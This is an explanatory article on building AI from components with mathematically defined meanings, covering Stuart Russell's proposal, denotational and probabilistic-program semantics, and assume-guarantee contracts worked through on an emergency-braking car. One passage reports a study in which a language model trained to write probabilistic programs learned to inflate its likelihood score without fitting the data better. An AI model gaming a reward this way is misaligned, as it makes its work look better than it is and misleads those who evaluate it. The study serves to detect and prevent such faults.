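# Compositional semantics of AI components and what it buys for verification and assurance

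## The proposal to build AI from parts whose meaning is known

In compositional semantics, the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Arithmetic has this property. In 3 + (2 × 4), replacing the bracket with 8, or with (10 − 2), leaves the total at 11 because the bracket affects the total only through its value. Some AI researchers want to build AI systems the same way, from components (pieces with stated inputs and outputs) that each have a mathematically defined meaning. They would then reason from facts about the components to facts about the whole system.

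The proposal's main aim is safety. Whoever decides whether a system may drive a car or control a reactor needs to know how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. This is hard to predict for the leading AI systems of the 2020s. Each is built around a very large neural network, a circuit with billions of adjustable numbers that were set by training on data rather than chosen by engineers.

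### Russell's definition

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, made this proposal to the US Senate in July 2023. The written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), is mostly about risk and regulation, but near the end it lists four lines of research on systems that are safe by design. One is "well-founded AI", in which systems are built on a "rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate" and their builders can derive the properties of the whole agent (a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them) from well-defined components and the structures that combine them. The other three are systems that learn human preferences, "formal oracles" that can take only provably sound reasoning steps, and formal methods, the established branch of computer science that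 proves programs correct.

A semantic substrate is, roughly, the language in which the builders write the parts, together with rules that fix what each expression stands for (its denotation, such as a function or a probability distribution). It is decomposable if dividing a large expression into parts also divides its meaning into the meanings of those parts. Russell's examples in the testimony are logical and probabilistic knowledge systems. His example in *Safe AI*, a set of slides from that May, is probabilistic programming languages. A program in such a language describes a random process, and a computer can use that description to infer the likely causes of observations.

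One program in the slides deals with fake accounts. A few lines specify that most people are honest, that an honest person has one login and a dishonest person usually has many, and that logins with the same owner almost always recommend each other when they do business. Together, these lines define a probability distribution over possible populations of people, logins and recommendations. A critic who doubts that honest people have only one login can find that line, change it and compute the consequences. A neural network trained to flag fake accounts may well use the same regularity, but it contains no line that a critic could find and change.

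In *Community Perspective*, a Schmidt Sciences interview from the same year, Russell explained "well-founded" by its results instead of its method. In his description, people can rigorously understand how a well-founded system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. A system can meet some of these demands without meeting the others. The rules of chess and the aim of a chess program fit on a page, yet its programmers cannot say what it will play next without running it. They can still prove that its next move will be legal. Safety often depends on this weaker kind of foresight, which puts a firm limit on what the system might do without predicting what it will do.

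Russell did not present this approach as ready for use. He conceded in the testimony that researchers lack the technical understanding to support a rule requiring developers to follow an accepted template with reasonably guaranteed safety, as builders of nuclear plants can. A year later, in the talk *AI*, Russell (2024) said more plainly that developers should build systems from elements people understand, combine them in ways people understand, and analyse the result as engineers analyse a power plant or an aeroplane. He contrasted this with trying to make a system safe after it is finished, and said that if researchers do the job right, "we don't have to do any testing". That seems to me too strong, even for his own comparison with power plants and aeroplanes.

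Aircraft makers test their designs in flight as well as analysing them, because a proof applies only to a model of the world, and the model has to be checked against reality.

Other groups share the hope. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, define a related family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, has a basic research programme that aims to integrate automated reasoning tightly with machine-learning components. The programme's page, *CLARA*, describes the usual industry practice as tacking reasoning components onto a language model, and rates the resulting assurance as weak.

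### Component-based design and end-to-end training

On Russell's account, the proposal is partly a return to older methods. For most of the field's history, he argues in his testimony, researchers broke intelligence down into parts, worked out each part mathematically and computationally, and combined the parts into working systems. This made AI resemble aeronautics or electronics, and designers could usually predict whether a given change would improve performance. With deep learning, the dominant method became end-to-end training, which adjusts all the learned parts of a system together to improve the performance of the whole, without fixing what passes between them. This method brought roughly human-level results in speech recognition, translation and the recognition of objects in images, but it also produced systems whose inner workings Russell calls a mystery.

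A program can combine the two styles, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo does. It searches a tree of future moves, which is a traditional design, but uses neural networks to select the branches to explore and to evaluate positions. People understand the overall structure of such a program but not its learned components. The structure alone gives limited protection. Russell's group found that a human amateur could beat Go programs rated far above the human champion by playing in an unusual but legal style. Those programs also combined search with neural networks, and the search did not make up for what the networks had failed to learn.

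In an interview for *TI pioneer*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, Russell explains why the field moved away from parts with known meanings. He says programs are powerful but brittle. A small change to a program usually stops it working, so it is very hard to improve one gradually. Training consists of small adjustments, which circuits tolerate. Russell wonders whether someone could design a more robust programming language, in which code could change continuously and get better as it did so. He thinks the older technology may turn out to be the right direction, but he does not claim to have the answer and wants universities to work on the question.

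Many current AI systems have parts. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum, mentions laboratories that build agents with language models as components. But having parts is a much weaker property than having compositional semantics. For example, a language model may pass a plan to another program without any precise statement of what conditions the plan must meet for that program to act on it safely.

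### A car that brakes by itself

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a verification tool of the same name. Its example of a car with automatic emergency braking is simple but illustrates most of the ideas. The car has three main components. The perception system takes sensor readings and outputs an estimate of the distance to the car in front. The controller takes that estimate and outputs a signal to accelerate or brake. The brakes and the rest of the drive machinery carry out the signal. The controller is ordinary handwritten code. One of the sensors is a camera whose software is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour was determined by training on data.

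A specification states precisely what a component or system must do, but not how. For the perception system, a specification might be that its estimate is always within a certain margin of the true distance. For the controller, it might be that it signals full braking whenever the estimate falls below a danger threshold, which depends on the car's speed. The specification for the whole car, its top-level requirement, is that it never hits the car ahead. A component usually meets its specification only under certain conditions, and engineers write the conditions and the guarantee together as a contract.

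Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, either by proof or by tests that support a statistical bound. A proof suits the controller because its code is short and its specification covers only numerical inputs and outputs. Assurance is the broader notion of justified confidence that the car is fit for use on real roads. It requires verification plus reasons to believe that the specification is the right one and that its assumptions hold in practice. Usage varies, and DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) ties assurance to verifiability that humans can follow, based on automated logical proofs and vetted building blocks.

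The car also runs in a closed loop, so its actions change what it senses next. If the controller brakes late, the gap shrinks, and the camera's next picture shows the car ahead closer and perhaps at an odd angle. A fixed collection of photographs cannot reproduce this, because what the camera records on the road depends on how the car has been driving. The loop can amplify small errors or correct them.

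Suppose the manufacturer replaces the controller with a second neural network and trains it end-to-end with the camera's network, rewarding only good braking. The camera's network still passes a number to the second network, but nothing in the training requires that number to be a distance. It could be some mixture of distance, speed and road surface that happens to produce good braking. The specification "within a certain margin of the true distance" would then no longer apply, even if the car drives better than before.

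A manufacturer can test the whole car by running it through many simulated drives, counting the collisions and deriving a statistical bound on how often they happen. This is real evidence, and the regulators in the example ask for a result of roughly this form. But, as Vin and colleagues point out, any change to the system invalidates the earlier tests. New camera software gives different estimates, so the car brakes at different moments and gets into situations that the old car never met. Learned components make this problem worse because their makers retrain them often. With separate specifications, the manufacturer can re-examine the camera software alone. If the perception system still meets its specification, the rest of the argument holds, because it relies on the specification rather than the software itself.

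Testing the system as a whole also ignores what is already known about its parts, such as a sensor maker's guarantee about its own product. A more general limit is that tests are essential for finding failures, but passing them does not prove that a system is free of whole kinds of serious problems. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit that studies safety by design, gives this limit as a reason for its work.

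### The argument in four premises

Russell does not set out his case as a numbered argument, but a reconstruction needs at least these premises:

1. Every component has a defined meaning, which settles what it does with each possible input.
2. For every component, someone can establish a guarantee, at least under stated assumptions.
3. The guarantees combine, so that a guarantee for the whole system follows from them and from the way the components fit together.
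4. The combined guarantee is the one that people need.

If all four premises hold, the builders can know before a system goes into use that it has the property they care about. None of the premises follows from the others, so each needs its own test, given below. The braking car example gives some idea of where the difficulties lie.

Every component has a meaning in a trivial sense. The camera's neural network computes a definite function from images to numbers, and its weights describe that function exactly. But the manufacturer wants a description that connects those numbers to the road, which the weights do not provide. Whether a component has a meaning therefore depends largely on how useful a description must be to count as one.

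Guarantees are easy to obtain for the controller but hard for the software that interprets camera images, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "an image with a car in it" that covers rain, glare and a trailer loaded with mirrors. Without one, it is hard even to state the claim to be proved. Good average performance is not a substitute for a guarantee, as the Go programs showed.

The components' guarantees also have to fit together. If the perception system may overestimate the distance to the car ahead by some margin, the controller's danger threshold has to allow for that margin. Otherwise both components can meet their specifications and the car can still crash. The brakes have to slow the car enough in the distance that remains, and the overall guarantee depends on an assumption about how suddenly the car ahead can stop. For a car, this requires keeping careful track of the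 margins and assumptions. For larger systems that involve models, tools, people and institutions, RESI treats whether guarantees still hold when components are combined as a research question.

The last premise can fail even when every proof is correct. A car can meet the requirement "never hits the car ahead" by staying parked, or by braking hard at every shadow, which can cause a collision behind it. That requirement is at least clear. For general-purpose AI, Russell says that "safe" is too general to define, and he would instead make developers prove that their systems will not cross certain clear lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. In his statement to the Senate forum, he grants that a system could meet all such requirements and still do harm.

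## How a part is given a mathematical meaning

When people disagree about whether a program works, they usually disagree about numbers, lists, distances or payments, and rarely about the patterns of bits that the computer changes to run it. Denotational semantics is the branch of computer science that connects the text of a program with mathematical objects of this kind, without reference to any particular machine. *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages* (Scott and Strachey, 1971) introduced the method with an example small enough to give in full.

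### Meaning, clause by clause

The example starts from the difference between numerals and numbers. A numeral is a string of symbols, and a number is what the string stands for. In binary notation a numeral is either 0, or 1, or a shorter numeral with a 0 or a 1 added at the end. The meaning function V has one clause for each of these four cases, where n is any numeral:

- V⟦0⟧ = 0
- V⟦1⟧ = 1
- V⟦n0⟧ = 2 × V⟦n⟧
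- V⟦n1⟧ = 2 × V⟦n⟧ + 1

The double brackets separate the text inside them from the mathematics outside. We find the meaning of 110 by removing one digit at a time from the right: V⟦110⟧ = 2 × V⟦11⟧ = 2 × (2 × V⟦1⟧ + 1) = 2 × 3 = 6.

V appears on both sides, but each clause applies it only to a shorter numeral, so the process ends and the definition is not circular. The four lines would explain binary notation to someone who understood doubling but had never seen a binary numeral. They also let us say what it means for the school method of adding two numerals digit by digit, which is a procedure on symbols, to be correct: the numeral it produces must always stand for the sum of the two numbers. Scott and Strachey point out that the question of correctness made no sense before anyone had defined V.

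An expression with a variable, such as x × (x + 1), has no value until x is given one, so its denotation is a function from values of x to numbers. The meaning of a sum is still the sum of its parts' meanings, and products work the same way. For x = 3, the function gives 3 × (3 + 1) = 12.

Commands work similarly, except that they denote changes. If a state is a record of everything in the computer's memory, a command denotes a function from states to states, and running one command after another denotes applying one function and then the other. Loops are harder because their meaning refers to itself. Take the loop "while x is not 0, subtract 1 from x", and call its effect L. L(x) is 0 if x is 0, and otherwise it is L(x − 1). This equation determines L for 0, then for 1, then for 2, and so on, but not for negative x, where the loop runs for ever. A function that sent every negative number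 to 7 would also satisfy it. Scott and Strachey therefore choose the solution that is defined in as few cases as possible. They prove that such a solution exists if the functions involved never give a less definite output for a more definite input.

### Replacing a part with its equal

The expressions x × (x + 1) and x × x + x are different texts with the same denotation, so either can replace the other anywhere in any program in the language without changing the program's denotation. This works because the clause for a larger expression uses only the denotations of its parts, not their text. After the replacement, the expression just around the part has the same denotation as before, so the expression around that one does too, and so on out to the whole program. The argument holds regardless of what the rest of the program does, which is very useful when the rest is a million lines long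 or has not been written yet.

The guarantee covers only what the denotation records. Scott and Strachey stress that two functions with the same values are the same function, however they are defined. Bubble sort and merge sort both put a list in order, so they are the same function from lists to lists. But on a million items, bubble sort can need about 500 billion comparisons and merge sort about 20 million. If a braking controller has to answer within a hundredth of a second, replacing merge sort with bubble sort could cause a crash, and the clauses would not show the difference. An engineer who cares about time has to include it in the denotation, and then fewer parts count as equal. Side effects have to be included too. In Scott and Strachey's language, evaluating an expression can change the memory, so its denotation includes the new state as well as the value.

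Exact equality is also a strict requirement for a learned component. New camera software will rarely compute the same function as the old version, so for such parts engineers need the looser replacement that contracts permit.

### Parts that involve chance

Russell's example of a language with a decomposable semantics was probabilistic programming, so the method has to cover programs that make random choices. According to *Probabilistic Computations*, Dexter Kozen was the first to study the semantics of such programs, in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*, Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen describe the denotation of a probabilistic program as an operator on probability distributions over memory states. A probabilistic command turns one distribution into another, just as an ordinary command turns one state into another.

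A part that receives an input and then makes a random choice denotes a probability kernel, which is a rule that gives a probability distribution over outputs for each possible input. Suppose x is true when the car in front is dangerously close, and y is true when a sensor reports that it is. A two-line program describes them:

```
x = sample(bernoulli(0.3))
y = sample(bernoulli(if x then 0.9 else 0.2))
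```

Here bernoulli(0.3) is a coin that comes up true with probability 0.3, so the first line denotes a distribution that gives 0.3 to true and 0.7 to false. The second line denotes a kernel, in which y is true with probability 0.9 if x is true and 0.2 if x is false. Combining them means multiplying each probability from the first line by the matching one from the second.

| | y true | y false | Total |
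|---|---|---|---|
| x true | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.30 |
| x false | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1 |

The sensor reports danger with probability 0.41. Any other sensor with the same kernel could replace it, in this program or a larger one, without changing the totals. For continuous quantities such as distance, the sums become integrals. In the central clause of Staton's *Probabilistic Programs as Measures*, running one random part and passing its result to the next denotes integrating the second part's kernel over the first part's distribution.

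### Weights and posteriors

Usually the sensor's report is known and the danger is not. Suppose the sensor reports danger, so y is true. Only the first column of the table is still possible, with weights 0.27 for "x true" and 0.14 for "x false". These add up to 0.41, so we divide each by 0.41 to make them sum to 1. This gives the posterior, which is the probabilities given the report. The probability that the car is dangerously close is about 0.66, and the probability that it is not is about 0.34.

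The weights combine part by part. Once y is known to be true, the second line of the program multiplies the running weight by 0.9 if x is true and by 0.2 if x is false, whatever comes before or after it. The posterior also depends on the rest of the program, so the sensor alone doesn't determine what its report is evidence of. If dangerous gaps are rarer and the 0.3 in the first line becomes 0.01, the weights become 0.009 and 0.198, and the probability of danger after the same report from the same sensor falls to about 4%.

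Normalising too early can even destroy the evidence. By itself, the second line has a total weight of 0.9 when x is true and 0.2 when x is false. Dividing each case by its own total would make both weights 1. The program would then answer 0.3, the same as it would without the sensor's report.

Staton lets parts of a probabilistic program denote unnormalised measures, which assign weights to outcomes without requiring a total of 1, and treats normalising as a separate operation on a complete term. Some parts cannot be normalised because their total weight is infinite. For example, a program might draw a positive number x with probability density e⁻ˣ and then multiply the weight by eˣ. The two factors cancel, so every positive number has the same weight and the total is infinite. If the next line multiplies the weight by the density of another distribution on the positive numbers, the total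 returns to 1 and the whole program draws from that distribution. This is importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, and a semantics that accepted only normalised parts could not give a meaning to its middle step.

Normalising can also be impossible to carry out. In another of Staton's examples, a program tosses a coin until it comes up heads, counts the tosses, and then observes that a second program stops after exactly that many steps. The total weight is above zero if the second program ever stops, and zero otherwise. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, so none can decide whether an arbitrary posterior exists. The denotation defines the right answer but does not provide a way to compute it. Even in ordinary cases, computers mostly estimate posteriors by random simulation, and the denotation does not give the size of the error after a given number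 of steps.

Some ways of assigning weights give inconsistent results when combined. Suppose a language had a command that gave weight 1 to each real number, and a program drew r uniformly between 0 and 1, drew s with this command, and checked whether they were equal. For each r exactly one s matches, so "true" gets weight 1. If the program drew s first, r would equal it with probability 0, so "true" would get weight 0. The order of two independent draws would therefore change the result. Staton avoids this by using only s-finite kernels, which are sums of sequences of kernels with bounded totals, and he shows that every program in his language denotes one. Vákár and Ong (2018), in *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels*, develop the theory further and accept his argument that these kernels are exactly the right counterpart for first-order programs, which do not pass functions as data.

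Programs that do pass functions around, for example to draw a random curve and fit it to data, need different foundations. Heunen, Kammar and colleagues (2017), in *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory*, explain that standard probability theory has no general way to treat the functions between two of its spaces as another such space. They replace those spaces with "quasi-Borel spaces", which allow it. Probability on the real numbers and other well-behaved spaces is the same in both theories, as *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) notes.

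### A fault that the semantics can define

This precision has had a practical use in AI. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write probabilistic programs and rewarded it for programs that assigned high probability to a data set. Within the first few steps of both training runs, the model produced some programs that scored higher without fitting the data any better. These programs did not keep their total probability across all possible data sets to 1. A real statistical model does, so it can make some data sets more probable only by making others less probable.

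Under the denotation, a program has the fault exactly when the weights it assigns to all possible data sets do not add up to 1. The sensor program does not have it, since 0.41 and 0.59 add up to 1. Karwowski and colleagues then define a restricted language and prove, by working through the ways of building a program, that no program in it has the fault, including programs that no model has written yet.

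The restriction limits which models can be written in the language. Of 1,163 published statistical models, 62% fitted a practical version of it with no changes or minor ones. The theorem also guarantees only that the score is a real likelihood, so a program can pass and still describe the data badly.

### The neural-network objection

A neural network meets the requirements of compositional semantics as well as any handwritten program. A typical layer takes a list of numbers v, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a second list b and replaces negative results with zero. The layer denotes the function that takes v to max(0, Wv + b), and the network denotes its layers' functions applied in order. Replacing a layer with another that computes the same function therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

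In a very small network, this is enlightening. If one unit computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the network adds the results, it computes the absolute value of x. For a network with billions of weights, the same clauses give an equally exact function, but nobody would say they understand it. A compositional denotation is therefore not enough to explain how a deep network works. This is a serious problem for Russell's phrase "decomposable semantic substrate", because, read literally, it fits matrix arithmetic.

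One answer is that the network divides in the wrong places. In *The Road to General Intelligence*, Swan, Nivel and colleagues (2022) want representations that are compositional and strongly typed, meaning that the language records what kind of thing each value is. In her foreword to the book, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that the representations in current deep learning "seem to have none of these properties". That is compatible with the layer-by-layer denotation, in which the layers do compose as functions on lists of numbers. But all lists of the same length have the same type, and nothing marks one entry as a distance and another as a speed.

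The objection is easier to assess if we distinguish three properties. A part has a denotation if the semantics determines what it computes. It has a short specification if we can state what the rest of the system needs from it far more briefly than we can fully describe its function. Its symbols refer as intended if they stand for the right things in the world, so that a variable called "distance" holds the distance to the car in front.

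Denotational semantics gives a symbol a mathematical meaning but, by design, does not establish what the symbol refers to in the world. Scott and Strachey specify only that each basic symbol of their language has "some given" meaning, which a separate model supplies. Two commands can be equivalent in one model and different in another. The mathematics works equally well whether the radar that supplies "distance" is working or unplugged. This applies to handwritten code as much as to trained networks. Swan and colleagues make symbol grounding a central requirement of their own design, partly as a criticism of older symbolic AI, whose logical predicates they call opaque.

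The premise that every component has a defined meaning constrains components only if it also requires a short specification and the right reference. Components vary widely in how well they meet these requirements.

### Four parts compared

A sorting routine is a good example of a part with a clear specification: the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. This specification stays the same if an engineer replaces ten simple lines of code with several hundred fast ones. It fully determines the routine's denotation, the function it computes, when the items are plain numbers, but not when they are customer records sorted by surname. Two customers called Jones can come out in either order, so two routines can meet the specification but compute different functions. Reference hardly matters, since the routine works the same way whatever the items stand for.

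A Kalman filter is a standard algorithm for tracking something through noisy measurements, such as the gap to the car in front. It predicts the next value, takes a reading, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. Suppose it predicts a gap of 30 metres with a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 4, and the radar reads 33 metres with a variance of 12. The filter moves its estimate a quarter of the way, 4 / (4 + 12), to 30.75 metres, and the estimate's variance falls to 3. The filter's specification is that its output is exactly the posterior if the gap changes according to a known linear rule and all the errors follow normal distributions of known size. A probabilistic program for the same problem would therefore have the same denotation, so an engineer can replace the slow general method with the fast filter.

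But the filter, unlike sorting, depends on what its inputs refer to. If the radar has locked on to a crash barrier, the filter will track the barrier, even though its calculations are correct. Its stated uncertainty will not reveal the mistake, because the variance formula does not use the reading. If the radar had read 60 metres in the example, the estimate would have been 37.5 and the variance would still have been 3. Someone has to check from outside the filter that its assumptions hold.

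With an image classifier, the specification is also a problem. We can prove some short statements about its output, such as that its probabilities add up to 1, but the car needs the output to be "car" when the picture shows a car. As with the braking car's camera, nobody can state that condition in terms of pixels. The missing specification is itself a problem of reference, and training may have tied the label "car" to something that merely tends to appear alongside cars.

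Learning does not determine whether a component has a short specification. A handwritten program that calculates income tax may have no specification much shorter than the tax code, which is about as long as the program. A trained network that only has to keep a temperature between two limits has a very short specification, although proving that the network meets it may take a lot of work. The length of that proof is another possible measure of how well people understand the network.

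A language model denotes a probability kernel, just like the second line of the sensor program. It takes a text and returns a distribution over the next word or piece of a word, and repeating the step gives a distribution over whole replies. The aim of its initial training, predicting text well, can be described briefly, but a user wants true and useful answers, and no one has a mathematical definition of those. Because the output is in a human language, the sentence "the valve is closed" means something definite to an engineer who reads it, whatever computation produced it. The kernel assigns that sentence a probability given the preceding text, and unless that text includes a reading from the valve, nothing connects the sentence to the valve's position.

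For some tasks, a language model's lack of a specification matters less because its output can have one. Karwowski and colleagues trained a model that was as opaque as any other, but it wrote programs in a language with a precise semantics, and a checker could reject a faulty program without knowing anything about the network that produced it.

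## Contracts between parts and the rules for combining them

A denotation records everything that a part computes, but the parts around it usually depend on much less. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed describing a command by two conditions. The triple {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before the command S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For example, {x ≥ 1} x := x − 1 {x ≥ 0} is true, because subtracting 1 from a number that is at least 1 leaves at least 0. If the next command takes the square root of x, it needs x ≥ 0, and we can see that the first command ensures this without knowing how either command works.

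Hoare's conditions apply only at the start and finish of a program. A braking controller runs for as long as the car does, and the road changes while it runs, so engineers state conditions on whole traces instead. A trace records the states that a system and its surroundings pass through, one per time step. For the car, each state might list the true distance to an obstacle, the estimated distance, the brake signal and the speed. A contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of traces. The assumption A contains the traces on which the surroundings behave as the component needs, and the guarantee G contains the traces on which the component does its job.

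Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, trace the idea of contracts from Hoare's logic through work on concurrent programs and software design to systems with physical parts. The version that uses sets of traces comes from Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*. They had in mind aircraft and car makers, who buy whole subsystems from suppliers and had been finding errors late, when they put the subsystems together. Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, set out the theory in more than 270 pages, but it relies mostly on a few definitions.

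### Satisfaction, saturation and refinement

The theory also treats a component M as a set of traces, the ones compatible with how M behaves. The perception system's set restricts which estimates can occur at which true distances, and it allows any braking behavior. The brakes' set restricts only what the brakes do, so it allows any estimate at any true distance. When engineers connect two components, both restrictions apply, so the joined system is the intersection M₁ ∩ M₂.

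A component M satisfies the contract (A, G) if M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that the guarantee G holds on every trace of M where the assumption A holds. The contract allows M to have any trace outside A, so we can add all of these traces to G without changing which components satisfy the contract. The new guarantee is G ∪ ¬A, or "A implies G", where ¬A is the set of traces outside A. A contract in this form is called saturated.

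Without saturation, comparing contracts can wrongly rule out an acceptable replacement. Suppose the old camera software assumes clear weather and guarantees an error of at most 2 m. The new software assumes nothing about the weather and guarantees an error of at most 2 m when it is clear and 5 m in fog. The new software is an acceptable replacement, but its guarantee allows a foggy trace with an error of 4 m, which the old guarantee, read literally, forbids. After saturation, the old guarantee includes every foggy trace, so the conflict disappears.

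For saturated contracts, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′. (A, G) then assumes no more and guarantees no less than (A′, G′), so every component that satisfies (A, G) also satisfies (A′, G′). New camera software that satisfies the refined contract can therefore replace the old, even if it computes a different function.

Under this definition of satisfaction, a component with no traces satisfies every contract, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Such a component would stop everything around it from continuing, but real components cannot refuse their inputs. A usable theory therefore has to distinguish the connections a component controls from those it does not, as Benveniste and colleagues do.

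### The contract of two joined parts

If C₁ = (A₁, G₁) and C₂ = (A₂, G₂) are saturated contracts for two components, the contract for the pair is:

- guarantee: G = G₁ ∩ G₂
- assumption: A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee follows from saturation. A component satisfies a saturated contract exactly when all its traces lie inside the contract's guarantee. So M₁ ⊆ G₁ and M₂ ⊆ G₂, and the traces of the joined system lie in both G₁ and G₂.

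For the combined system, the surroundings need only ensure A₁ with the help of the second component, and A₂ with the help of the first. The assumption A₁ ∩ A₂ would be too strong, because it would make the surroundings meet every requirement of both components, including those that one component meets for the other. If the controller assumes accurate distance estimates, for example, the perception system supplies them, and the driver shouldn't have to. Incer and colleagues credit Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport with first stating this principle.

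The formula follows from it. On any trace, either A₁ holds or the second component has broken its guarantee, which gives A₁ ∪ ¬G₂. By the same reasoning, the other condition is A₂ ∪ ¬G₁. Expanding the intersection of these two sets gives the union of four terms: A₁ ∩ A₂, A₁ ∩ ¬G₁, A₂ ∩ ¬G₂ and ¬G₁ ∩ ¬G₂. Because the contracts are saturated, every trace outside G₁ lies in A₁, so A₁ ∩ ¬G₁ is ¬G₁. Likewise, A₂ ∩ ¬G₂ is ¬G₂. The union therefore simplifies to (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G₁ ∪ ¬G₂, which is the formula above.

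Composition also preserves refinement. If C₁′ refines C₁ and replaces it, the joint guarantee shrinks or stays the same and the joint assumption grows or stays the same, so the new composite refines the old one. A manufacturer can therefore re-examine only the component that has changed. The formula extends to any finite number of contracts, and *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the resulting contract as the strongest one that a system satisfies when each component satisfies its own.

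The engineer still has to check that the combined system can be used in some environment, because the formula gives a result and its theorems hold even when it can't. This happens when the controller's guarantee includes commands that the brakes' assumption always rules out. No environment can then prevent the conflict, and the composite assumption contains only traces that the components never produce.

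### A car approaching a stationary obstacle

Suppose the braking car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. T is the controller's threshold for braking.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The sensors are within their rated conditions | The estimate is within 2 m of the true distance |
| Controller | None | Once the estimate is T or less, it signals full braking until the car stops |
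| Brakes | The road allows braking at 6 m/s² | From 0.5 s after the signal, the car slows at 6 m/s² or more until it stops |

The controller has to keep signalling until the car stops because the distance estimate can fluctuate. At a true distance of 44 m, the estimate could be 43 m and then 46 m. If the controller released the brakes at 46 m, the argument would no longer hold.

During the delay the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. Braking from speed v at a deceleration a takes v² / 2a, which is 400 / 12 = 33.3 m, so the car needs 43.3 m to stop. The estimate may be 2 m too high, so when it reaches the threshold T, the obstacle may be only T − 2 metres away. T must therefore be at least 45.3 m. If T is 45.3 m and the estimate is 2 m too low, the car starts braking at 47.3 m and stops 4 m short of the obstacle, which is harmless.

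For any speed v, the same calculation gives T = 2 + 0.5v + v²/12, which is 15.3 m at 10 m/s and 92 m at 30 m/s.

The camera software developers need only the 2 m figure, and the brake developers need only 0.5 s and 6 m/s². New software with an error of at most 1 m can go into the car without further argument. Software with an error of up to 3 m does not refine the contract, so the manufacturer would have to raise the threshold to 46.3 m to use it. An absolute limit of 2 m is an idealisation for a camera, and probabilistic contracts instead limit how often the error exceeds 2 m.

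Now it rains, and the road allows braking at only 4 m/s². The car may begin its half-second delay 43.3 m from the obstacle and start braking with 33.3 m left, but it now needs 400 / 8 = 50 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s, or 42 km/h. Every component has satisfied its contract, including the brakes, which guarantee 6 m/s² only on a road that allows it. The composite contract inherits this assumption, so it is also satisfied, and the proof is still valid even though its assumption is false on this road.

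On the wet road, the threshold has to be 10 + 50 + 2 = 62 m. For the argument to use this threshold, the brakes need another contract, which assumes that the road allows a deceleration of 4 m/s² and guarantees at least that much. One component can have several contracts, and Benveniste and colleagues combine them by taking the union of the assumptions and the intersection of the saturated guarantees. The combined contract covers any road that allows 4 m/s² and keeps the stronger guarantee on dry roads. But the controller cannot detect road conditions. It can always brake at 62 m, which is 16.7 m earlier than necessary on a dry road, or the manufacturer can add a road-condition sensor, with its own contract and assumptions.

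The result also assumes that the obstacle is stationary and that the car detects it before coming within 45.3 m of it. It therefore does not cover a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars 30 m ahead.

### Checking one part at a time

Contracts can organise a design before any component exists. Once the components exist, a verifier needs to check whether they have some property P when joined. A direct check has to consider their joint states, which multiply, so two components with 1,000 states each can have a million.

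The usual notation for a piecemeal check resembles Hoare's. The triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The basic assume-guarantee rule, usually credited to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, has two premises:

- ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: M₁ ensures P if its surroundings satisfy A.
- ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ satisfies A whatever its surroundings do.

The conclusion is ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩, where M₁ ∥ M₂ is the joined system. If ten states are enough to describe A, each premise involves at most 10,000 combinations, so the two checks together involve about fifty times fewer combinations than the direct check. For the car, M₁ could be the controller, the brakes and the road, M₂ the perception system, P "the car does not hit the obstacle", and A "every estimate is within 2 m".

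*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that, for a class of communicating programs, the rule is sound, meaning it never gives a false conclusion, and complete, meaning that if the joined system has property P, some assumption A makes both premises true. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes the rule as simple but quite useful in practice, and says its main restriction is that it does not support circular reasoning.

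### When each part relies on the other

In a closed loop, M₂ often cannot ensure A by itself. Suppose the camera is accurate to within 2 m only while the obstacle is at least 5 m away, because nearer objects don't fit in the picture. The controller, with its threshold raised by 5 m, keeps the gap at 5 m or more only while the estimates are accurate. Let p be the statement that the estimates are accurate, and q the statement that the gap is at least 5 m. Then p and q imply each other, but this doesn't prove that they are true, because both implications also hold when p and q are both false.

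The composition formula avoids this mistake. The camera's contract is (q, q implies p) and the controller's is (p, p implies q). Together they guarantee only that p and q are both true or both false, and the composite assumption is "p or q". So if something outside the pair makes either p or q true, both are true.

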